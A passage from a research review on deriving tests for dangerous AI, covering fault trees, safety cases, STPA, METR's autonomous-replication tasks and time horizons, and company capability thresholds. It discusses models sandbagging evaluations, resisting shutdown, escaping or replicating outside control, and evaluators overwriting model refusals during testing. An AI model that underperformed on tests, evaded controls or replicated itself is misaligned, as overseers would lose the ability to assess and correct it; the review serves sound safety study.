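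How much damage an omission does depends on where in the tree it occurs. The missing event $h$ spoils only one of the four path sets, so a tester who had shown that the system could neither earn money nor break into computers would still be right to clear it. A mistake in the definition is worse, because even with a complete and accurate tree, a tester would clear the terrorist's chemical-weapons model, which the definition doesn't cover. An omission can also lead a tester to count too many systems as dangerous. This happens if a dangerous system must also be inclined to do these things, because the tree leaves that requirement out.

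Engineers know this problem well. Vesely and colleagues imagine designers who consider only events with a probability of about one in a thousand or more, and ignore rarer ones of around one in 10,000. The designers add backups that reduce the risk from the events they considered to one in a million. They now think the system is a hundred times safer than it is, because the ignored events have become the main danger. Vesely and colleagues take a naively calculated failure probability like $10^{-16}$ to mean that the system will fail "at a much higher probability in a way not considered".

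Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as covering only the faults that lead to its top event and that the analyst judges realistic. Each unwanted outcome needs its own tree. The method therefore supports the commenter's proposal to derive tests from a stated outcome, but not the demand for a single definition. An analyst could draw one tree for loss of control and another for misuse without saying what the two have in common.

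### Working backwards in AI safety

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a way to build one for advanced AI in six steps:

1. Define the whole collection of AI systems, other software and people, and the decision about deploying it.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
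3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the model.
4. Divide the collection into smaller subsystems.
5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Assess whether subsystems could cause one together.

They say they modelled these steps on methods like FMEA, which works from the bottom up, but the second step works from the top down. In that step, the developer replaces the vague claim that the AI won't cause a catastrophe with claims specific enough to argue about, such as that the model will not leave the company's servers. The approach therefore combines both directions, and it starts from a list of outcomes rather than one definition of dangerous AI.

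Developers use tests to argue that a system is unable to cause these outcomes. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, thinks of strategies that would lead to each outcome. It then designs "proxy tasks", with the aim that any system that fails them can't carry out the strategies. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the unacceptable outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. One strategy is to survive and copy themselves on the internet at a profit until they have a lot of money. One proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had derived tasks from a similar scenario in 2023.

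Clymer and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, but it shows how easily the chain of reasoning can fail. Mechanical Turk is one of many ways to earn money online, and these sit under an OR gate, so failing at one proves very little. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if every version of the strategy requires the skill that the task measures.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) builds that requirement into its definition of "precursory capabilities". These are "but for" skills, without which an AI model could not perform a certain action. In the worked example, $a$ was meant to be one of these. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, would like standards bodies to agree on a list of the precursors to each highly dangerous capability, ordered from the most basic to the most worrying. Companies could then promise particular safeguards for each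 precursor a model acquires. He thinks this would be clearer than current thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people can interpret differently.

He anticipates the objection that such a list would be incomplete and out of date, because people understand AI capabilities poorly and an international standard usually takes about three years. He proposes to start with what experts already agree on, first among companies and later in formal standards, and to keep updating the list.

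To clear a system, a tester needs only one complete path set, not the whole tree. If experts agreed that every route to some disaster requires one skill, testers could check for that skill even if the experts disagreed about everything else. But the experts would have to be right about every route, including ones nobody has thought of. People can use a partial list of routes to decide what to watch for long before they can use it to show that they are safe.

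Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some strategies. They therefore want developers to argue that their red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people or AI systems that might use them. They also recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. They took the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry criticised safety cases for directing attention away from what might fail.

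Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set a standard that this kind of argument would have to meet. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they require a safety argument to be logically valid, sound and "indefeasible". In a valid argument, the conclusion follows from the premises, and a sound argument also has true premises. An indefeasible argument is, roughly, one that no overlooked fact would overturn.

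The worked example shows why all three matter. The argument "Self-sustaining requires $a$; the system lacks $a$; so it isn't self-sustaining" is valid, but the thief makes its first premise false, so it is unsound. Someone who hadn't thought of the thief could not have known this. The completeness of the tree is an assumption, and its defenders need to support it with evidence, as they would any test result. Barrett and colleagues would also have them show that their simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand, which would apply to treating each ability as simply present or absent.

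They tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The concern was that the agent might scheme against the company. They changed the decision, the system and the safety argument during the analysis. Vesely and colleagues had noticed the same thing in ordinary engineering, where analysts ideally set a system's boundaries before starting but may have to change them when new information appears. Both observations count against the idea that a definition must be finished before testing begins. The trial also revealed that an attack on the means of checking safety could itself be a route to harm, which is easy to leave out of a tree that contains only the AI's abilities.

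### When nothing breaks

Some engineers doubt that a tree of failures suits AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a system can be dangerous even when every component works as intended. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent, which can range from leaked data to human extinction, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst next maps who or what controls what, including how instructions go out and how information comes back, and asks how each instruction could be unsafe. People might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it isn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it going for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks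 for what could cause each of these failures.

The instruction to shut down an AI system might not come in time because the AI acts faster than its overseers can follow or has hidden what it is doing. It might also not come because the overseers depend on the system. Barrett and colleagues describe people who recognise that they ought to switch it off but don't, because a business or public service relies on it, powerful investors object, or they have staked their own reputations on it. This is event $e$ from the worked example. An analyst who started with a list of dangerous model capabilities would probably never consider it, whereas one using STPA would do so routinely.

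STPA produces a table of ways things might go wrong, which prompts people to think about their own system. Its drawback is that it doesn't produce a path set. Barrett and colleagues filled in such a table for one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI while it is in use. They left out self-modifying systems and groups of AI agents. They found the method straightforward to apply to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages for bomb threats, but they did not compare it with other methods, and they say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every route to loss of control. Because the analyst can name as many losses as seem important, STPA too works backwards without needing one definition of dangerous AI.

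### Can a test show that a part is missing?

So far the worked example has assumed that a tester can find out whether a system has ability $a$. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can put a lower bound on what a system can do, but no upper bound. A system that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may not have found the way to bring it out.

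Their main evidence is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit a common software flaw called a buffer overflow. In the original benchmark, it succeeded with 5% of the flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Reading the 5% as a sign of safety would therefore have been a serious mistake.

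This objection weakens the definition-first approach more than the list approach. Both rely on the same kinds of test, so it applies to both. But the tree's particular advantage was that one missing part could settle the matter, and Barnett and Thiergart think a test can't establish that a part is missing. They add that the problem is worst for systems acting on their own. When people misuse a model, only the abilities they can bring out of it matter, but a misaligned system might use abilities its testers never discovered, or deliberately fail a test. The commenter's definition is about a system that acts on its own, so the tests derived from it would mostly be of the less reliable kind.

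Another difficulty with precursory capabilities is that they may give no warning. A danger can't arrive before a skill it requires, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could arrive together, for example because a single advance in training produced both.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested two ways to deal with failed tests earlier that year. One is to train the system further on human demonstrations of the task and then test it again. A second failure is much better evidence that the system lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can provide the demonstrations, and nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has discovered. Clymer and colleagues concede some of this, noting that a system might succeed by a strategy the demonstrations don't cover, or that a sufficiently advanced one might resist the training.

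The other suggestion is to require a safety margin. Testers give the system easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it fails even those, modest improvements in technique are unlikely to make it dangerous. This seems convincing for GPT-2, the example Clymer and colleagues use, but less so as systems improve. They expect that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities, which would leave no margin to measure. The jump from 5% to 100% also suggests that the margin has to be very wide.

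Developers can also take away a system's means of causing harm instead of relying on its inability to do so. For example, they can cut off its internet access so that it can't break into other computers. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. It narrows the question from whether the system could ever do something to whether it can get around these particular restrictions. That is an improvement, but the answer still depends on a red team failing to find a way around them and on nobody stealing the model and running it elsewhere.

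Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests for misuse could work in principle. Testers don't need to know everything a model can do, only to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of it, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and the advantage mostly disappears if attackers get hold of the model itself. Still, derived tests might be able to clear a system of some misuse risks but not of loss of control.

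The tree is more reliable when testers use it to show that a system is dangerous. They need to find every member of one cut set, and tests are good at finding abilities. Overlooking a route doesn't invalidate the result either. If $a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$ are together enough for danger, they are still enough after someone discovers the thief. The result would be wrong only if the analyst had left out a requirement, such as a tendency to use these abilities, and that would be an error on the side of caution.

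A developer could therefore use the tree to decide when to stop, without using it to declare a system safe. Barnett and Thiergart similarly recommend that companies set conservative red lines and halt development when an evaluation crosses one, at least until the companies can make a more principled argument for safety. They would set those lines much lower than if the tests were reliable, because real abilities may be well above measured ones.

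## What happened when an evaluator started from a definition?

METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, has probably tried the definition-first approach more fully than any other evaluator. In 2023 it defined a kind of AI system that would be hard to contain, chose tasks that such a system should be able to do, and tested leading models of the time on them. It later gave that definition lower priority, and its best-known measurement today is not defined in terms of danger.

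### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to know how close AI agents were to surviving in the world on their own. They called the relevant abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

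- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install itself on new machines and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try a different one.

In the third condition, "itself" means the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools).

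This is a more detailed version of one of the commenter's three properties. A system capable of ARA can sustain and copy itself, but it doesn't have to elude human control or do harm to meet the definition.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer out of METR's definition because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if somebody had leaked or stolen the model. A stolen model doesn't need to escape, and the thief could train it further to bring out more of its abilities. In the fault tree example, overlooking theft made a dangerous system look safe. The definition avoids that mistake by allowing for theft, so the tester only has to ask whether the system could keep itself running afterwards.

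Harm isn't one of the four conditions either, but it is why they matter. Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system can spread large numbers of copies outside human control, people can no longer be very confident about what it can't do. They would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over several years. The copies could spend money on improving themselves, perhaps in areas such as weapons design, or train more advanced successors. Even crude crimes like blackmail could do serious damage on that scale. ARA therefore serves more as a point beyond which other reassurances about a system become unreliable than as a description of a dangerous system.

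The words "to the extent that" also make ARA a matter of degree. The definition doesn't specify an amount of money or a number of copies, so it has the same gap as the commenter's sketch.

### The twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. In each agent, a program gave the model a goal, the model wrote down its next action, and the program carried it out and reported the result. This repeated until the agent finished or got hopelessly stuck. The simplest agent could run commands on a computer. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of the job to new copies of themselves.

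The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to two that the researchers considered nearly as hard as ARA. One was to trick a particular student into giving up a university password. (The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the agent's emails.) The other was to retrain an openly available language model to handle longer texts. Tasks of intermediate difficulty included creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service and setting up a language model on a rented server.

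The researchers wanted every task to be easier than ARA. They were "fairly confident" that an agent capable of ARA in messy, real conditions would solve most or all of the twelve tasks, so an agent that failed many of them was probably well short of the threshold. This is the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues later recommended. The researchers also wanted the tasks to vary in difficulty and obstacles, so that one new skill wouldn't raise all the scores at once.

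The step from the definition to the tasks was looser than in a fault tree. Setting up a model on a rented server clearly relates to the second and third conditions. Counting the dogs in a picture relates less directly to any condition, although the agent was supposed to do it by finding suitable software or getting a human to help. The fourth condition, adapting to failure, had no task of its own, but the harder tasks all required it. Nobody showed that the twelve tasks covered everything ARA requires, but they could still rule ARA out as long as an agent capable of ARA would have passed them.

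The study measured capability, not propensity. GPT-4 and Claude often refused to take part in something unethical, and the human overseers then replaced the refusal, such as "I cannot complete this task", with a sentence in which the model promised to make a plan. This usually stopped further refusals. In one attempt at the password trick, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions.

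### What the agents managed

Each agent tried each task once, and 9 of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four agents found the password in the files. At least one agent also made the phone call, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election result on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

The failures were often clumsy. The agent trying to trick the student took more than a hundred actions, with almost no human intervention, and produced a plausible draft email, but it had researched a different person with the same name. Its copy of the university's login page would not have fooled anyone, and it ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong thing on a hosting company's website. Another agent had to make sure its own software would restart after a crash. It guessed the software's location wrongly, then ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the real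 program had been on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from capable of ARA, and that casual users were highly unlikely to get these models close to it without further training. They did not extend the first conclusion to the models themselves, since someone could build a better agent from the same model. They also did not think the tasks gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests during training.

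The evaluators had some evidence that training a model for one purpose could improve other abilities. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to survive on its own. The earlier version could also take in less text at once, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that developers would notice these abilities emerging just by keeping track of what they were training a model to do.

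The definition-first approach worked fairly well here. With a definition, the researchers knew what to look for and could draw a conclusion about a whole system instead of reporting twelve unrelated scores. That conclusion was easy to reach, though, because the agents did so badly, and a narrow failure would have been much harder to interpret.

### The threshold loses priority

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes reconsidered the scenario for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. They found no decisive barrier that would stop AI agents from spreading on a large scale outside human control. METR still prioritized measuring general autonomy over a dedicated threshold for this scenario. General autonomy matters for this scenario and several others, so measuring it is useful even if rogue agents turn out to be a minor part of the danger.

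Safety researchers have disagreed about how useful an ARA threshold is. Some who don't find ARA a very compelling threat model still think ruling it out is a natural way to rule out most of the relatively direct danger from a system. They reason that a system that can't cover its own costs and rent a server is very unlikely to manage something harder, like resisting a determined effort to shut it down. They add that if a system does have ARA, it needs only moderate skill at improving itself for the situation to become frightening, and that testers would struggle to rule out that skill because there are so many routes to it.

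Sceptics reply that ARA is a low bar. A decent software engineer could probably do most of what it involves, while the more plausible routes to catastrophe require expert or superhuman hacking. Rogue agents would also have far less computing power than the leading companies, so they would fall behind unless the companies slowed down.

A low bar suits a tester who is trying to show that a system is safe, but it is less useful once systems start to pass. The test can then no longer show that a system is safe, and the tester needs a different one to find out whether it is dangerous.

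ARA also bounds only the danger from a system operating on its own. An AI inside the company that made it might have access to valuable computers and code without earning money or renting anything, and it could do serious damage there while failing every ARA task. So the argument for using ARA as a bound is good for the kind of danger the commenter described, but much weaker for AI systems that people put in positions of trust.

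### Task time horizons

METR's later measure starts from work in general. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run, and the model may finish the task much sooner.

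To find the horizon, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. Then it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's 50% horizon is $h$, the curve gives the model's chance of success $p$ as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an imaginary model with $h$ of two hours and $\beta$ of 1. On a 30-minute task its odds are four to one, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On an eight-hour task the odds are reversed and it succeeds 20% of the time.

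This calculation does not include harm, control or replication. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, but they started each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would.

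The measure has shown a clear trend, which the twelve tasks could not. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Models then began to outgrow the tasks. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

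Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work, because people have to do them first. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Duan's worry that benchmarks become less useful over time therefore applies to a measure of general ability too.

Even below 16 hours, the figures are less exact than they look. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the human times might be inflating the leading models' 50% horizons. Correcting these errors could lower the horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon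 to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR released another update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the growth is easiest to see where a computer can check the answer.

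A critic could say that METR's time horizon mostly measures work on clear-cut problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a computer has to mark the answers. METR partly agrees: it describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's daily job.

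### Did METR need the definition?

On one reading of this history, the definition was unnecessary. METR produced its most influential measurement after moving away from ARA, and someone with no interest in safety could have invented that measurement. The 2025 paper presents the time horizon as a way to interpret benchmark results by comparing AI with people, which is a different purpose from detecting a dangerous system. If a general measure of ability gives an earlier and clearer warning than tests derived from a definition, evaluators might as well have started with that measure.

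The other reading is that the definition had already served its purpose by showing which general abilities matter. The 2023 study supports this, since Kinniment and colleagues ended it by suggesting that later researchers use more tasks, look for ones on which performance improves smoothly, and extrapolate the trend. That is close to a description of the time horizon. Three of them, Kinniment, Goodrich and Barnes, also contributed to the November 2026 update.

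METR has continued to choose what to measure based on concern about a particular danger. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR plans to look for better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control as part of its capabilities research. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5 as a step forward in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. As well as scoring the model for that evaluation, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

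More recently, METR has studied AI that speeds up AI research and investigated several of the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one. Human researchers still controlled the process. The subject isn't entirely new, since ARA's third condition already included a system's ability to improve itself, but METR is now studying a company and its staff as well as a model.

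The second reading fits the record better, but it only partly supports what the commenter asked for. METR needed some idea of the danger to decide that autonomous work was worth measuring. It doesn't seem to have needed the four exact conditions, and nobody derived the time horizon tasks from them. A rough threat model might have led METR to measure the same thing. One organisation's history can't settle that, since nobody knows what METR would have measured if it hadn't defined ARA.

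No number of hours on METR's time-horizon curve marks the point at which a developer should stop, which the definition at least tried to identify. A long horizon in software also doesn't show that a system could survive on its own. ARA requires all four abilities, so a system that is too weak in any one of them doesn't qualify. The time horizon can hide such a weakness because it summarises performance over many tasks.

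That weakness can be large. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Several of the 2023 agents got stuck on websites. A system with a 16-hour software horizon might still be unable to open an account with a hosting company, and so might fail to rent the computers it needed. A tester would find this out only by checking that step.

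## How do lists of known dangers work, and what do they leave out?

METR started from a description of one kind of system, but AI companies more often start from a list of dangerous things that a system might be able to do. They test for each one separately and decide in advance how to respond if a system can do it.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up an early list of this kind. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, and they listed nine dangerous capabilities:

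- **cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection once inside;
- **deception:** telling believable lies and keeping track of what to withhold;
- **persuasion and manipulation:** changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't;
- **political strategy:** planning how to gain and use political influence;
- **weapons acquisition:** getting into existing weapons systems or helping to build new weapons;
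- **long-horizon planning:** making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles;
- **AI development:** building new AI systems or adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks;
- **situational awareness:** knowing that it is an AI model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use;
- **self-proliferation:** breaking out of its environment, earning money and renting computers to run many other AI systems.

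Self-proliferation overlaps with METR's ARA, but it also includes escape, which METR left out. The other eight entries cover dangers that ARA tests don't measure directly.

Besides testing for these capabilities, Shevlane and colleagues propose "alignment evaluations", which test how likely a model is to use its capabilities for harm. They suggest checking whether a model resists shutdown, seeks power, pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. They would also test how well it resists malicious users, so a model that readily helps a terrorist would do badly on alignment even if it had no aims of its own.

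Their list contains a thin definition of dangerous AI. They call a model highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. "Extreme" means something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. Unlike the commenter's three-property sketch, this definition could cover the terrorist's chemical-weapons model.

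Shevlane and colleagues' list has nothing like a fault tree. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, but left the question of which combinations are worst to later research. They also deliberately omitted generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although they recognised that these might matter. That omission could be important because a dangerous plan can depend on an ordinary skill, such as using websites, which some of METR's agents failed to do. Someone listing alarming abilities would probably leave out such a skill, which an analyst working backwards from the plan would probably include.

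They set aside two kinds of risk. One is the risk of a model doing an important job badly, which they thought existing tests could handle. The other is structural risk, which depends mostly on how AI interacts with society. They thought model evaluations were less informative about this kind. A gradual handover of government to AI would probably count as structural, so it is missing from their list for roughly the same reason that it was hard to fit into a definition.

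### How OpenAI uses its list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns a list into rules for developing and releasing models. The company tracks three kinds of capability most closely and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
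| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks on cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

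Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests for each category. It decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as work with outside experts or in a laboratory. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards.

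The testers use their best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Like Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Within a category, the tests can be quite systematic. For biological weapons, specialists wrote questions on five stages of making and using one: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They worked backwards from a particular weapon to the steps someone would have to take, and didn't need a general theory of dangerous AI to do so.

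A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits in the 2025 document to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. Under the previous version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk". Some experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others worried about the changes.

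What should follow a Critical rating became a practical question in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, and that it had paused much of its work on a model called Astra until the work met a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. In November, it released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI claimed that this model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

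So the threshold did make a difference, since the company paused work and restricted access. But the company decided much of what Critical would mean in practice only when a model was about to reach that level. A developer that had started from a definition of dangerous AI would have faced the same problem, because it would still have had to decide what to do with a system that met the definition.

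Other companies have set similar thresholds in different words. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes the versions Google and Anthropic used in 2024. Google's threshold for biological weapons was a model that significantly helps a non-expert compared with "other means". Anthropic asked whether a model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline can change whether a model crosses the threshold. If "other means" includes rival AI models, each new model may seem only a small step beyond the last, and none need cross it. A fixed date avoids this problem because newer models don't raise the baseline.

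OpenAI has proposed standards that don't depend on a list of dangers. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a leading model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed setting shared thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Like METR's time horizon, perplexity would let people follow progress without first agreeing on what is dangerous, but no perplexity value marks where danger begins.

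### Rules of admission

Somebody has to decide what goes on a list. Karnofsky observed in December 2024 that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He thought this was forgivable in early drafts, and proposed some criteria of his own. OpenAI published its criteria four months later. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability most closely if the risk from it is:

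- **plausible:** someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- **measurable:** testers have, or can build, evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm;
- **severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- **net new:** nobody could have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021;
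- **instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Together, these criteria come close to defining dangerous AI, for OpenAI's purposes, as AI that makes possible some new and enormous harm that arrives too suddenly to prevent or that nobody can repair. This list therefore does have an idea of danger behind it, contrary to a common objection to the list approach.

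Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on what testers can do, not on the danger itself. It makes sense for a company deciding which tests to run, but it would make no sense in a definition of danger, because a threat doesn't become harmless when nobody knows how to test for it. The list of tracked capabilities therefore isn't a list of the worst dangers. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of "research categories" for dangers it wants to understand better before tracking them.

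Persuasion illustrates how the criteria work. Suppose a model can change people's votes much more cheaply than any past campaign could. The risk is plausible, and researchers can measure it by counting how many people change their minds. It is arguably net new, since the cost would be far lower than in 2021. Severity is harder to show, because nobody can easily predict whether a manipulated election will lead to thousands of deaths. The harm may also be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, because it builds slowly and voters can often replace a bad government.

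OpenAI doesn't publish a step-by-step assessment like this one, but reached the same result. It removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria. It now handles those risks by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

Karnofsky put persuasion on his list. He was looking for "tripwires", capabilities that would oblige a company to either have strong safeguards in place or delay its work. A tripwire needs a plausible threat model, and the threat must be hard to reduce with cheap, quick measures. Without strong safeguards, the capability must have a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Its description must be precise enough to guide the design of tests, and it must be something that might emerge fairly soon.

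His bar for damage is lower than OpenAI's, and he doesn't require the harm to be sudden or irreparable. He also counts some harms that are hard to value in money but may be just as serious. His six tripwires therefore include a large fall in the cost of professional persuasion. The other five are helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, helping a moderately resourced state make far worse ones, greatly improving such a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

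Karnofsky's criteria exclude fraud, for example. A model that was very good at fraud could do a lot of damage at first, but he expects banks to respond to early incidents by improving their detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI. The damage might then never become large enough to meet his criteria. This is a sensible way to keep a list short, but it depends on a forecast of how banks would respond.

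To keep the tests valid, Karnofsky also suggests that evaluators describe a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. In one example, a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. If a model passed the limit eval itself, people would have no practical way left to rule out the danger and should probably assume it was real. These cheaper tests resemble the proxy tasks that Clymer and colleagues derived from an unacceptable outcome, but Karnofsky works backwards from one tripwire at a time.

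One of OpenAI's research categories, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), comes close to what the commenter asked for. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, which covers all three of the commenter's properties. OpenAI did not track ARA as closely as its three main categories because it considered the threat model too immature.

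The entry excludes systems that do these things using capabilities from the tracked categories. A system that earned money through highly skilled hacking would come under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same ability twice, but it puts the self-sustaining system in different places on the list depending on how it earns money. So a list can include a description of the whole dangerous system, but its other entries aren't derived from that description. Deriving them that way is the part of the commenter's proposal that most clearly separates the two approaches.

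### A ranking of missing benchmarks

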